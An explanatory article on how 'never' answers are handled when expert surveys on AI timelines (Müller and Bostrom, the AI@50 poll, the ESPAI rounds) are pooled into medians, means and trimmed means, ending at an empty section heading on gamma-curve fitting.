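# How "never" answers are handled when AI timeline surveys are combined into one forecast

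## What does a "never" answer say, and why can it not be averaged like a date?

In AI timeline surveys, people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) estimate when machines will reach some milestone, usually human ability or better across most kinds of work. Writers often call that milestone artificial general intelligence (AGI), though survey designers tend to prefer their own definitions. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, cite a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists from the early 1970s, and their own questionnaire of 2012 and 2013 drew 170 replies. A much larger series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran with collaborators in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

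Most readers come away from such a survey with a year. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) by 2047, derived from the 2,778 respondents of the 2023 round. The peer-reviewed version, published under the same title by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues in 2025, gives the same year. HLMI means machines that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The survey also asked about "full automation of labor" (FAOL), the point at which machines could do the same for every occupation, and the year for a 50% chance of that was 2116.

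Each of these years summarizes hundreds of replies, some of which are not years. A respondent asked when the chance of HLMI will reach 90% may answer "never". To combine the replies into one forecast, an analyst must leave that answer out, count it as infinitely late, replace it with a large number, or fit a curve to the person's answers that accounts for it. Surveys have different rules for this, and the choice changes some summary figures a great deal and others not at all.

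### Cumulative curves and two kinds of median

A careful forecast of an uncertain event gives probabilities for a range of dates. For example, someone might give HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within 8 years, a 50% chance within 25 and a 90% chance within 80. Joining these points on a graph gives a cumulative curve, or cumulative distribution function (CDF), which shows the probability that the event has happened by each year. In symbols, F(t) = P(T ≤ t), where T is the time of arrival. The curve can never fall, because anything that has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2050. The person's 50% year is the year when the curve reaches 50%, and the 10% and 90% years are defined the same way.

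The curve need not reach 100%. If someone gives a 30% chance that HLMI never arrives, their curve levels off at a ceiling of 70%. Statisticians call a distribution of dates with a ceiling below 100% "defective", and the gap between the ceiling and 100% is the probability of never.

One way to build a cumulative curve for a group is to average the respondents' probabilities for each year. The year in which this pooled curve reaches 50% is easy to confuse with the median answer, which is the middle one of the respondents' own 50% years. Suppose three people give 50% years that are 10, 20 and 100 years away. The median answer is 20. If the first person gives a probability of 60% for year 20 and the third gives 1%, the average with the second person's 50% is 37%, so the pooled curve reaches 50% later than year 20. The third person's low probability pulls the average down, but the median answer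 would still be 20 if that person had said 25 instead of 100.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports different results for the median answer and the pooled curve in the 2016 round. The median answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was 100 years, while the pooled curve reached 50% only after 122 years. For a 10% chance, the median answer was later than the pooled curve, at 50 years against 20. The question's wording may explain some of the difference, since the pooled curve also includes people who answered in a different format. Readers may confuse the two measures because the "medians" in the paper's account of its statistics are points on the pooled curve.

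### Two question formats and four ways to answer "never"

Designers of these surveys collect points on a person's curve in one of two ways. In a fixed-probabilities question, they set the probabilities and the respondent supplies the years. For example, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) asks "How many years until you expect" a 10%, a 50% and a 90% probability of HLMI existing. In a fixed-years question, the respondent instead supplies the probability that HLMI exists in 10, 20 and 40 years. For occupations, the years are 10, 20 and 50. In 2023 the team randomly assigned each respondent to one format for the whole survey.

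Asking for the year by which an event reaches a given probability and asking for its probability by a given year sample the same curve, so the two formats are equivalent in principle. But respondents answer them differently, as Grace and colleagues noticed in 2016. In 2023, the year by which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) had a 50% chance of arriving was 17 years away among people who supplied years and 34 years away among people who supplied percentages. The formats also give people who doubt that HLMI will ever arrive different ways to express that doubt.

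The most explicit "never" answer is a ticked box. For each of three probabilities, Müller and Bostrom let people choose a year between 2012 and 5000 or tick a box marked "never". The ESPAI questionnaire has only a blank to fill in, but some people typed "never" or "infinity" into it. Grace and colleagues took these answers to mean that the probability would not reach the stated value at any finite date. Respondents can also enter a huge number. Someone who writes ten million years has formally given a date, but hardly anybody would defend it as a forecast, and analysts have no firm cutoff beyond which a very late date counts as "never".

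The fourth way to answer "never" is to write 0% at every year, which is the only way to do it in the fixed-years format. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) tabulates the raw answers from the 2023 round, and the 15th percentile for FAOL is 0% even at 50 years. So roughly 15% or more of these respondents saw no chance of FAOL within 50 years, and the median answer was only 10%. A row of zeros is "never" in effect, because it gives an analyst no date to work with. Yet it also fits a person who confidently expects FAOL in 200 years. Some respondents do expect it that late, since in the other format the 85th percentile of the answers for a 50% chance was exactly 200 years. An analyst can't tell these two beliefs apart from three percentages that stop at year 50.

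### What "never" means beside each probability

A person who answers "never" at the 90% mark claims only that the total probability of HLMI ever arriving is below 90%. That person may still think HLMI quite likely. For example, someone who thinks the total probability is 70% could, without contradicting themselves, answer 10 years for the 10% mark, 40 years for the 50% mark, and "never" for the 90% mark. "Never" at the 50% mark means a total probability below 50%, and at the 10% mark it means a total below 10%, which is close to the flat denial that "never" expresses in ordinary speech.

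Taken together, the three answers place a person's ceiling within a band. Müller and Bostrom counted 2 ticks of the "never" box at the 10% mark, 7 at the 50% mark and 28 at the 90% mark (1.2%, 4.1% and 16.5% of respondents). If nobody ticked "never" at one mark and then gave a date at a higher one, subtraction turns these totals into numbers of people:

| 10% mark | 50% mark | 90% mark | Total probability of arrival | Respondents |
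|---|---|---|---|---|
| date | date | date | 90% or more | up to 142 |
| date | date | "never" | from 50% to just under 90% | 21 |
| date | "never" | "never" | from 10% to just under 50% | 5 |
| "never" | "never" | "never" | below 10% | 2 |

So 21 of the 28 people who ticked "never" somewhere thought HLMI at least as likely as not. It would be wrong to describe the 16.5% as researchers who believe that HLMI will never come. But the bands are wide, so a ceiling of 51% and a ceiling of 89% lead to the same pattern of answers, and no other question in the survey distinguishes them.

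A "Never" answer tells us even less when a poll has no probability marks. At AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, participants chose the earliest time at which machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Müller and Bostrom report that 50 of 123 chose "Never" and another 50 "More than 50 years". Somebody who gave the idea a 40% chance and somebody who gave it none could both have picked "Never", so the resulting 41% is not comparable to any of the three percentages from the later survey.

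Wording also matters within a single questionnaire. The first question in Müller and Bostrom's survey asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, and 17.8% of respondents selected "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Taken literally, that answer implies "never" at all three probability marks, but only two people ticked "never" at the 10% mark. Some people may also tick "never" to protest against the question, much as the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus refused to fill in this questionnaire because he thought it biased, but every answer is counted at face value.

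### A panel of five

A small example shows why "never" is hard to average. Five panelists each state the number of years until HLMI has a 50% chance of existing. Four say 10, 20, 30 and 60 years. The fifth says "never", meaning that the probability that HLMI will ever exist is below 50%, which could be 45% or zero.

If the analyst leaves out the fifth answer, "never", the other four are 10, 20, 30 and 60 years, which have a median of 25 and a mean of 30. If the analyst keeps it and counts it as infinitely late, the median rises to 30 and the mean becomes infinite, because a sum with one infinite term is infinite. Software usually won't accept infinity as a date, so an analyst may enter a large number of years instead. The mean then depends on the number chosen. With 100 years it is 44, and with 1,000 years it is 224.

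| Treatment of the fifth answer | Median (years) | Mean (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 25 | 30 |
| Counted as infinite | 30 | infinite |
| Replaced by 100 years | 30 | 44 |
| Replaced by 1,000 years | 30 | 224 |

(That 30 appears both as a mean in the first row and as a median in the others is a coincidence of the numbers.)

A median depends only on the order of the replies. "Never" comes after every date, so an analyst can compute the median without deciding how late "never" is. A mean also requires a number of years for each reply, so the analyst has to substitute some number N for "never". The mean of this panel is then 24 + N/5. The four real dates contribute the 24 years, and the rest comes from a number that no panelist gave. An analyst could produce any mean above 24 by choosing N, although an N below 60 would put "never" ahead of a real date.

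Even without any "never" answers, a few very late dates pull the mean later, because nobody can predict an arrival before today but there is no limit on how late a prediction can be. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median year for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2040 and the mean was 2081, counting only the people who gave a year.

The effect is extreme in the ESPAI answers. For FAOL in the fixed-probabilities format, Adamczewski lists median answers of 40, 70 and 100 years at the three marks, and means of about 508,000, 784,000 and 1,010,000 years. Grace and colleagues replaced typed words such as "never" with 100 million years. About half of the 774 people who received the FAOL questions, some 390, saw this format, and four entries of 100 million years among them are enough for a mean of roughly a million years. By the same calculation, the HLMI answers could include about four such entries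 at the 90% mark, where the mean is 457,000 years, and none at the 50% mark, where the mean is 1,310 years and the median 20. If the data behind those means include the 100-million-year replacements, people again answered "never" for HLMI mostly at the 90% mark.

Adamczewski points out that averaging respondents' years at each probability would produce a group curve that places any chance of the event, in effect, infinitely far off. Averaging their probabilities at each year avoids this problem, because even a person who answers "never" has a probability for 2050, even if it is 0%.

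## What happens when "never" answers are left out?

The simplest way to deal with "never" answers is to drop them and summarize the dates that remain. In the panel of five, this lowered the median from 30 years to 25. Because dropping them removes the latest answers, the median can only move earlier or stay the same.

### How far the median moves

The shift depends on how many people answered "never". Suppose n people reply and a share s of them answer "never". If an analyst puts all the replies in order, the dates come first and the "never" answers stand at the end. The median answer has half of the replies before it, so it stands at position n/2. But only (1 − s)n of the replies are dates. As a fraction of the way through the dates, the median of all answers therefore stands at

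(n/2) / ((1 − s)n) = 0.5 / (1 − s).

An analyst who drops "never" answers reports the median of the remaining dates. If a share s of all respondents answered "never", only (1 − s)/2 of all respondents gave that date or an earlier one.

| Share answering "never" | Median of all answers, as a percentile of the dates | Median of the dates, as a percentile of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 52nd | 48th |
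| 16.5% | 60th | 42nd |
| 41% | 85th | 30th |

If more than half of the respondents answer "never", the median answer is "never", so the group has no median date. Dropping those answers would still produce an ordinary-looking year.

The formula gives a percentile, not a number of years. Moving from the 50th to the 60th percentile may make the date five years later if most of the dates near the middle are close together, or fifty years later if they are far apart.

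Dropping "never" also changes what the median measures. Suppose each person in a poll either names one date or answers "never". Let s be the share who answer "never", and let G(t) be the share of all respondents whose date is t or earlier. Among the people who named a date, that share is G(t)/(1 − s). This has the same form as the conditional probability that an event happens by time t, given that it happens at all, which is P(T ≤ t)/P(T < ∞). So the median of the dates is a forecast of when the event will happen if it happens, with s used as the probability that it never does.

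The condition is less simple with probability marks. If someone's curve levels off at 70%, they answer "never" at the 90% mark, and the analyst drops that answer. But their curve still implies a forecast of the date if HLMI arrives. Dividing all their probabilities by 0.7 gives that forecast, and its 90% year is the year in which the original curve reaches 63%. A true conditional forecast would include that year. Because the analyst instead leaves the person out at that mark, the median there describes only respondents who were at least 90% confident that HLMI would come eventually.

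### Müller and Bostrom's survey

Müller and Bostrom's survey shows the effect at all three marks. They sent it to four groups, and 31% of those invited replied.

| Group | Replies | Median, 10% mark | Median, 50% mark | Median, 90% mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Participants in two 2012 conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
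| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most-cited authors in AI | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

People who belonged to more than one group received one questionnaire, but Müller and Bostrom counted their reply once for each group, so the total of 170 may include a few people twice.

HLMI had a lower bar here than in ESPAI. It meant a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a ...". Respondents also had to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", so the forecast was already conditional. Someone who expected a war or a collapse to end AI research was supposed to ignore that possibility, so a "never" answer should express doubt about the technology itself.

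Müller and Bostrom left the "never" ticks (2, 7 and 28 at the three marks) out of their medians, means and standard deviations. If all 170 people answered at every mark, the effect on the medians is easy to locate:

- At the 10% mark, 168 dates remain. The median of all answers is one place further along than the published median.
- At the 50% mark, 163 dates remain and the published median is the 82nd of them. The median of all 170 answers lies between the 85th and the 86th, at about the 52nd percentile of the dates.
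- At the 90% mark, 142 dates remain and the published median lies between the 71st and the 72nd. The median of all answers again lies between the 85th and the 86th, which is now the 60th percentile of the dates.

The three published medians are therefore based on three different sets of people. The 21 respondents who gave a date at the 50% mark and "never" at the 90% mark count toward the 50% median (2040) but not the 90% median (2075).

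Some respondents may have left the question blank. In PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, a page of remarks from the survey, one anonymous person says they have "no interest or opinion about the above questions". But a few blanks would hardly matter, since ten of them would only turn the 60th percentile into the 61st.

Converting these percentiles into exact years requires the individual answers. Müller and Bostrom wrote that they had put the raw data on a companion site, but the address in the paper now leads to a page on PT-AI, the site of the conference series, that only cites the paper. PT-AI's results page has the same medians and "never" counts as the paper but no individual answers, so the exact years are not available from either page.

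A rough estimate is still possible because the published means and standard deviations constrain the shape of the distribution. A log-normal curve is a common choice for waiting times with a long tail, and its median and mean determine it completely. At the 90% mark, the median is 63 years after 2012 and the mean is 171. The log-normal curve with those values has a standard deviation of about 430 years, reasonably close to the published 396, and its 60th percentile falls in 2102. At the 50% mark, the same method gives a standard deviation of 155 years, compared with the published 153, and moves the median from 2040 to 2042.

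These estimates assume a particular shape for the distribution, and the agreement in the standard deviations mostly checks the far tail rather than the middle. People also tend to give round years, so if the 82nd to 86th dates at the 50% mark were all 2040, the median would not move at all. But the contrast between the 50% and 90% marks is probably real. Leaving out "never" answers made little difference to the 50% result and may have brought the 90% result forward by about 25 years.

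### What the 2075 result became

Müller and Bostrom's abstract gives the respondents' median estimate as a one in two chance of HLMI around 2040 to 2050, "rising to a nine in ten chance by 2075". The 2040 to 2050 estimate is still accurate, because a shift of two years fits easily within that range. The 2075 figure needs a qualification, because it comes only from people who named a year. Of the 142 who did, about half named 2075 or earlier, unless many people chose exactly 2075. That is roughly 42% of all 170 respondents. Another 16.5% thought the probability would never reach 90%.

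The discussion at the end of the paper is less cautious, calling it "fair to say" that experts think AI systems will very likely, "with 90% probability", reach overall human ability by 2075. If everyone is counted, including those who answered "never", the median respondent probably did not think this.

Müller and Bostrom report the "never" counts directly below the tables of medians, with a note that they "did not enter in to the averages above", so a careful reader can apply the formula. But AI Impacts' summary page, *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, lists the medians without the "never" box. In MIT Technology Review (2016), the AI researcher Oren Etzioni criticized Bostrom for publishing these results without response rates or the wording of the questions, but restated the last result as 90 percent by 2075 without mentioning "never".

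The popular blog Wait But Why (2015) went further, telling teenage readers that "over half of the group of AI experts" were almost certain that AGI would arrive within the readers' lifetime. On the estimate above, a majority of all respondents reached 90% confidence only around 2100, when a reader who was fifteen in 2015 would be 100.

The same blog post also covers a poll that the writer James Barrat ran at a conference on AGI. Participants chose between "by 2030", "by 2050", "by 2100", "after 2100" and "never". The post lists all five results and comments on how small the share for "never" was, at 2%. Anyone who copied Barrat's results copied the "never" answers too, because they were listed with the rest, whereas the other survey tallied them separately beneath a table of years, where they were easy to leave out.

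Leaving out "never" answers can also distort comparisons between groups. Müller and Bostrom describe the philosophy conference participants as often critical of claims that AI progress will be easy, so this group may have answered "never" more often. The published counts of "never" answers cover only the whole sample. If 14 of the 28 "never" answers at the 90% mark came from this group of 43, its median over all answers would be at the 74th percentile of the dates it gave. The published 15-year gap between this group's median (2080) and the AGI group's (2065) could then considerably understate their disagreement.

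### The AI@50 poll, with and without "never"

At the AI@50 conference in 2006, "never" was a far more common answer. Müller and Bostrom reprint the results in enough detail for an exact recalculation. On the question about simulating human intelligence, 6 people chose "within 10 years", 3 chose 11 to 25 years, 14 chose 26 to 50 years, 50 chose more than 50 years, and 50 chose "never".

Twenty-three people expected arrival within 50 years, which is 19% of all 123 answers but 32% of the 73 that remain without "never". If s is the fraction of answers that were "never", leaving them out multiplies the within-50-years share by 1/(1 − s), or about 1.7 here. The median stays in the "more than 50 years" category, whether it is the 62nd answer with "never" included or the 37th without it. That category has no upper end, so we can't tell from the poll whether the median year moved by a decade or by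 centuries.

Two other questions from the same conference, about when people would understand the brain well enough to simulate human thought, had different results. One was about the brain's architecture and the other about its basic operations, or "mental steps".

| Milestone | "Never" | Within 50 years, all answers | Within 50 years, "never" left out | Median, all answers | Median, "never" left out |
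|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulating every aspect of intelligence | 50 of 123 (41%) | 19% | 32% | more than 50 years | more than 50 years |
| Understanding the brain's architecture | 15 of 110 (14%) | 46% | 54% | more than 50 years | 26 to 50 years |
| Understanding its basic operations | 19 of 89 (21%) | 49% | 63% | more than 50 years | 26 to 50 years |

(For the last question, the categories read "within the next 50 years" and "within the next 100 years or more".)

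Leaving out "never" answers moved the median into an earlier category when they made up 14% of the total, but not when they made up 41%, because of where the category boundaries fell. For both questions about the brain, slightly under half of all answers were within 50 years, so a small reduction in the total moved the median into that range. The "never" share alone therefore isn't enough to predict whether the headline result of a poll like this will change.

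Etzioni's own 2016 survey is closer to the first case. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, he asked experienced AI researchers when they expected superintelligence, meaning an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Of 80 respondents, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose "never". Without the "never" answers, the share expecting superintelligence within 25 years rises from 7.5% to 10%, and the median stays beyond 25 years.

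Readers often see such polls side by side. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, an online guide to Bostrom's book, has a table that lists the AI@50 result as "82% predict more than 50 years (>2056) or never". A few rows down, the table gives the medians for Müller and Bostrom's four groups, which exclude "never" answers. The 2006 AI@50 participants look far more skeptical, partly because their "never" answers are included. When those are excluded, 68% of the remaining answers predict more than 50 years.

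### When is it reasonable to leave them out?

There is a good case for leaving out "never" answers, because whether HLMI will ever exist and when it will exist are different questions. Someone who thinks HLMI is impossible can't say whether 2040 is likelier than 2090. A planner who wants to know how long there is to prepare needs a date that assumes HLMI will arrive. If two groups agreed about that date but disagreed about whether HLMI would ever arrive, the median of the dates would show their agreement, while the median of all answers would mix the two questions. Excluding "never" answers also keeps the mean finite without the need to replace them with an invented number.

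Some "never" answers may not be forecasts of the intended milestone. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* cites Luke Muehlhauser's cautions that many voters in the 2006 poll were probably college students and that some may have taken "every aspect of human intelligence" to include consciousness. A person who answered "never" because they thought machines can't be conscious was not predicting what machines will be able to do. It is hard to object to leaving that answer out, but the poll doesn't distinguish such people from those who doubted machines would have the capabilities, so an analyst who drops every "never" drops both groups' answers.

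The main objection is that the condition goes missing, as it did with 2075. A less obvious problem arises when someone repeats a survey to look for a trend, as Müller and Bostrom suggested doing with theirs. Suppose that the fifth member of the panel of five, whose "never" stood beside dates of 10, 20, 30 and 60 years, changes that answer to 100 years. The reported median rises from 25 years to 30, even though the only person who changed their mind became less skeptical. Similarly, if all 28 people who ticked "never" at the 90% mark in Müller and Bostrom's survey had later switched to some date in the 2200s, the published median would have moved from 2075 to the old 60th percentile, perhaps around 2100, which would have looked like growing doubt.

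Surveys can also miss people who would answer "never" because those people don't respond. Müller and Bostrom worried that people who thought HLMI was unlikely or a confused idea would be less likely to reply, so they pressed a random selection of the 379 non-respondents to answer. Only three did. Their answers showed no sign of this bias, but three answers are too few to rule it out, so the true share of "never" could be higher than 16.5%.

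Leaving out "never" answers is defensible as long as the year is reported as applying only to people who named one. A short note is enough, such as "2075, among the 142 people who named a year; 28 others answered 'never'". Omitting the count of "never" answers does little harm at the 50% mark, where only 7 people answered that way, but at the 90% mark it changes what the typical respondent appears to believe.

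## What happens when "never" is counted as an infinite or very large date?

An analyst can keep "never" answers by treating each one as infinitely late. As in the panel of five, this causes no problem for the median, which depends only on the order of the replies.

Counting "never" as infinite also prevents a false trend that can appear when "never" answers are dropped. If someone switches from "never" to a very late date, dropping "never" answers adds a late date to the sample, which can make the combined forecast later even though that person's forecast became earlier. If "never" counts as infinite, the switch moves one answer earlier, so it can't move any percentile later.

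### Which percentiles stay finite

The same reasoning applies to percentiles other than the median (the 50th). If a share s of respondents answer "never", the dates fill the first 1 − s of the ordered list, so any percentile below 1 − s is a date and any percentile above it is "never". The table applies this to two polls. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 16.5% answered "never" at the 90% mark for HLMI, and in the AI@50 poll, 41% answered "never" to the question about simulating human intelligence.

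| Percentile of all answers | Fails when "never" reaches | HLMI, 90% mark (16.5% "never") | AI@50 (41% "never") |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50th | 50% | a date | a date |
| 75th | 25% | a date | "never" |
| 85th | 15% | "never" | "never" |
| 90th | 10% | "never" | "never" |

Including "never" answers can make an upper percentile much later even when it still falls on a date. If a share s of the answers are "never", the p-th percentile of all answers is the p/(1 − s) percentile of the dates. At the 90% mark for HLMI, the 75th percentile of all answers is therefore the 90th percentile of the dates. On the log-normal curve used to estimate the median, including "never" answers moves the median from about 2075 to about 2102 and the 75th percentile from about 2175 to about 2390, though these are rough estimates.

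Anyone who publishes a range from the 10th to the 90th percentile alongside the median would report a range from a date in this century to "never". This is accurate because more than a tenth of the respondents gave no date for 90% confidence, though it looks odd in a table.

### A stand-in number makes the mean arbitrary

The mean has no such tolerance, because one infinite reply among a thousand makes it infinite. In the panel of five, with real dates of 10, 20, 30 and 60 years, a stand-in number N for "never" gave a mean of 24 + N/5. More generally, if m is the mean of the real dates, then

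mean of all answers = (1 − s)m + sN.

If "never" is counted as a distant year N, each year added to N moves the mean forecast s years later, where s is the share of respondents who answered "never". With 16.5% "never" answers, choosing an N one century later moves the mean 16.5 years later, even though nobody has changed their forecast.

Müller and Bostrom published enough data to try replacing "never" with a large date. Their respondents could choose any year up to 5000, so 5000 is the earliest substitute that cannot place "never" before a date they could choose. An earlier substitute, such as 3000, would probably have placed it before at least one actual answer. In the Greek group, the dates at the 90% mark had a mean of 2292 and a standard deviation of 675. Since nobody could answer earlier than 2012, these figures require at least one date after about 3700.

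The following means assume that all 170 people answered at every mark.

| Mark | "Never" answers | Mean, "never" left out (as published) | Mean with 5000 | Mean with 10,000 | Mean with 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 2036 | 2071 | 2130 | 13,777 |
| 50% | 7 | 2081 | 2201 | 2407 | 43,172 |
| 90% | 28 | 2183 | 2647 | 3471 | 166,529 |

At the 50% mark, for example, the mean of 163 dates is 2081. Adding seven entries of 5000, which make up 4% of the sample, raises the mean by 120 years, to about 2201. At the 90% mark, 28 such entries raise the mean by 464 years and the standard deviation from 396 to about 1,100 years.

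The published figure of 16.5% gives some support to the assumption of 170 answers, because 28 out of 170 rounds to 16.5%, while 28 out of 169 or 171 does not. But Müller and Bostrom may have divided by the total number of replies even if some people skipped a question. If ten people had left the 90% mark blank, the mean with 5000 as the stand-in would be 2676 instead of 2647, a small change compared with the effect of the stand-in itself.

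There is no better reason to use one of the last three columns as the group's mean than another. Choosing 5000 because it was the latest year allowed would make the mean depend on the design of the web form, and a form that ended in 3000 or 10,000 would have given a different stand-in. The median of all answers is the same for every stand-in in the table.

### ESPAI's rule: 100 million years

In their 2024 preprint on the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues say they removed non-numerical answers unless the meaning was unambiguous, as with "<20", which they changed to 20. They entered "never" as 100 million years and wrote, "Our analysis was insensitive to the value of this upper bound."

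The rule applies only to the fixed-probabilities format, since people in the other format gave no dates.

The 2025 journal version keeps both the rule and the claim of insensitivity. According to its appendix, however, Grace and colleagues used a different rule in 2022, replacing "never" with the latest year that other respondents had given. A later passage in the appendix, on data preparation for both rounds, mentions only the 100 million years. The two passages don't quite agree, but the first is more specific and is probably right about 2022. The appendix lists no cleaning rules for 2016, and the sample sizes it gives for that round count all responses, including any that cleaning would have removed.

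AI Impacts has since published a fourth round. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, reports that the team collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. It says the survey gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042 and of FAOL by 2098. Comparing mean answers across the four rounds would first require checking that the team coded "never" the same way each time.

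The 2022 rule is less arbitrary than using 100 million years in one respect, because it takes the value for "never" from the respondents' own answers. But it lets one person's answer set the value of everyone else's "never". In the panel of five, the latest date is 60 years, so "never" becomes 60 and the mean is 36. If the fourth panelist had said 600 years instead, "never" would also become 600 and the mean would rise to 252. The analyst would in effect be counting the most extreme date twice. Under the 2023 rule, the original panel's mean is about 20 million years. Its median is 30 years under either rule.

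The claim that the size of the stand-in makes little difference is believable for the headline years, because Grace and colleagues take them from curves fitted to each person's answers, and those curves barely change with the stand-in's size. A footnote in the preprint offers a little indirect support, since changes to the code and data cleaning between the 2022 and 2023 reports moved the 2022 result for HLMI only from 2059 to 2060. However, Grace and colleagues don't say whether the stand-in was one of those changes. The claim cannot be true for a plain mean of the replies, which grows in proportion to the stand-in once the stand-in is large.

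### Estimating how many people typed "never"

That sensitivity helps estimate how many "never" answers Grace and colleagues kept, which they don't report, although they give counts for many kinds of excluded answer. The means in Adamczewski's table of raw answers already suggested about four at the 90% mark for each milestone, and they also set an upper limit on the share of "never" answers at every mark.

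If a share s of the entries are 100 million years, those entries alone contribute 100,000,000 × s years to the mean. No reply can be negative, so the mean must be at least that large, and s can be no larger than the mean divided by 100 million.

| Milestone and mark | Median (years) | Mean (years) | Largest possible share of "never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAOL, 10% | 40 | 508,000 | 0.51% |
| FAOL, 50% | 70 | 784,000 | 0.78% |
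| FAOL, 90% | 100 | 1,010,000 | 1.01% |
| HLMI, 10% | 5 | 41.2 | almost 0% |
| HLMI, 50% | 20 | 1,310 | almost 0% |
| HLMI, 90% | 50 | 457,000 | 0.46% |

The last column is an inference, and it is valid only if the table includes the 100-million-year replacements. The numbers closely match what those replacements would produce, although Adamczewski calls these the answers "before any processing", which could mean that the table excludes them. The journal version reports 875 people for the HLMI question in this format. Four entries of 100 million among 875 people would add 457,143 years to the mean, and the table has 457,000. The FAOL means are close to what two, three and four such entries would produce among roughly 390 people. The counts also rise from one probability mark to the next, as expected, because anyone who answers "never" at 10% must also answer it at 50% and 90%.

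If there are four such entries for HLMI, the other 871 people's answers average at most about 360 years, given the rounding in the table. A stand-in of 10,000 years instead of 100 million would then have given a mean of at most about 400 years, so the choice of stand-in accounts for nearly all of the 457,000-year mean.

A very large numeric answer can distort the mean in a similar way. The mean at the 50% mark for HLMI is 1,310 years, which is too low to include any stand-in for "never". A single answer of one million years would account for 1,143 of those years, so the mean would depend mostly on one reply even if an analyst removed every "never".

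### Half a percent or sixteen percent?

At the 90% mark for HLMI, at most about 0.5% of ESPAI respondents typed "never", while 16.5% of respondents to Müller and Bostrom's older survey ticked it. At that rate, about 144 of the 875 ESPAI respondents would have answered "never", instead of at most about four.

The obvious explanation is the box marked "never". Respondents can tick it with one click, and they can see from its presence that the designers consider "never" a normal answer. When they see a blank after "how many years", they are likely to think of a number, and a skeptical respondent may write 500 or 1,000. Respondents also had to tick the box for any date after the year 5000, whereas ESPAI respondents could type a number of any size.

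Some ESPAI respondents who meant "never" may also have left the 90% field blank. The team required three complete pairs of years and probabilities for each milestone, and in 2023 it excluded 568 incomplete answers, about 3% of the total across all milestones. It excluded another 95 for having no numeric year, though it exempted "never" and equivalent answers. These counts don't distinguish respondents who left fields blank out of doubt from those who were in a hurry.

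But the box can't be the whole explanation. In Adamczewski's table, the 85th percentile for HLMI at the 90% mark is 100 years, so no more than about 15% of respondents gave any answer beyond 100 years, whether it was 150, a million or "never". Even if all of them meant "never", the share would still be slightly below 16.5%. The gap closes completely only if some people who would have ticked a box instead wrote 100 years or less, or dropped out of the data.

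The surveys also differ in ways unrelated to the form. Müller and Bostrom asked in 2012 and 2013, before most of the recent progress in AI, and many of their respondents were philosophers or other theorists. ESPAI's 2023 respondents had published in leading AI conferences and journals. The difference in definitions works in the opposite direction, since the older survey's lower bar for HLMI should have produced fewer "never" answers.

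The two percentages therefore don't show that belief in "never" fell by a factor of 36 in a decade. A survey team could measure the effect of the answer format by randomly giving half its respondents a "never" box and the other half a blank.

### Trimmed means

Analysts sometimes need an average as well as a median, for example to test whether forecasts have changed between two rounds. A trimmed mean is a compromise between the two. The analyst sorts the replies, removes a fixed share from each end, and averages the rest. If the "never" answers make up less than the share removed from the top, they are all excluded, and the result is the same whether they were coded as the year 5000 or the year 100 million.

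Trimming 20% from each end of the panel of five removes the 10-year reply and the "never", and the remaining replies of 20, 30 and 60 years average about 37 years. For Müller and Bostrom's 90% mark, 20% of the 170 replies is 34 from each end. The 34 removed from the top would be all 28 "never" answers and the six latest dates, so only dates would remain. Trimming 10% would remove only 17 of the "never" answers, and the other 11 would make the average infinite again.

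Unlike dropping "never" answers, trimming still treats them as late replies, as the median does. They count toward the share removed from the late end, and the analyst removes an equal number of answers from the early end. An analyst who just drops 28 "never" answers removes no early dates to balance them.

Grace and colleagues used Yuen's test to check whether forecasts in the fixed-probabilities format had changed between 2022 and 2023. Like an ordinary t-test, it divides the difference between two means by a standard error, but it limits the influence of extreme replies on both. It compares trimmed means, and it calculates the standard error from the spread of the replies after replacing each trimmed reply with the nearest one that remains. The team used a bootstrap version, which judges the size of the difference by repeatedly resampling the data.

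| 50% mark | Fall in trimmed mean, 2022 to 2023 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 12.5 years | 7.6 to 17.4 years |
| FAOL | 37.5 years | 13.1 to 62.0 years |

A t-test on plain means could easily have shown a shift in the opposite direction. Suppose k of the n people in one group answer "never", coded as a very large number N, and everyone else gives an ordinary date. The difference in means is then about kN/n, and the standard error is about N√k/n. N and n cancel, so the test statistic is roughly √k. With three "never" answers for FAOL in 2023 and nothing comparably large in 2022, the statistic would be about 1.7 in the direction of later forecasts, whatever dates the other several hundred people gave.

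Trimming also deals with the change of rule between the two rounds. In 2022 "never" was counted as the largest number anyone else had entered, and in 2023 it was counted as 100 million, so comparing the rounds without trimming would partly measure a change in data cleaning. At the 50% mark in 2023, "never" answers were under 1% of the replies for both milestones, so any ordinary amount of trimming, such as the common 20% at each end, removes them.

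Trimming even 20% of the replies from each end would be too little for a poll like AI@50, where 41% chose "never". An analyst would have to trim more than 41% from each end, and the average of the remaining replies, less than 18% of the total, would hardly differ from the median.

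## What does fitting a gamma curve to each respondent do to "never"?

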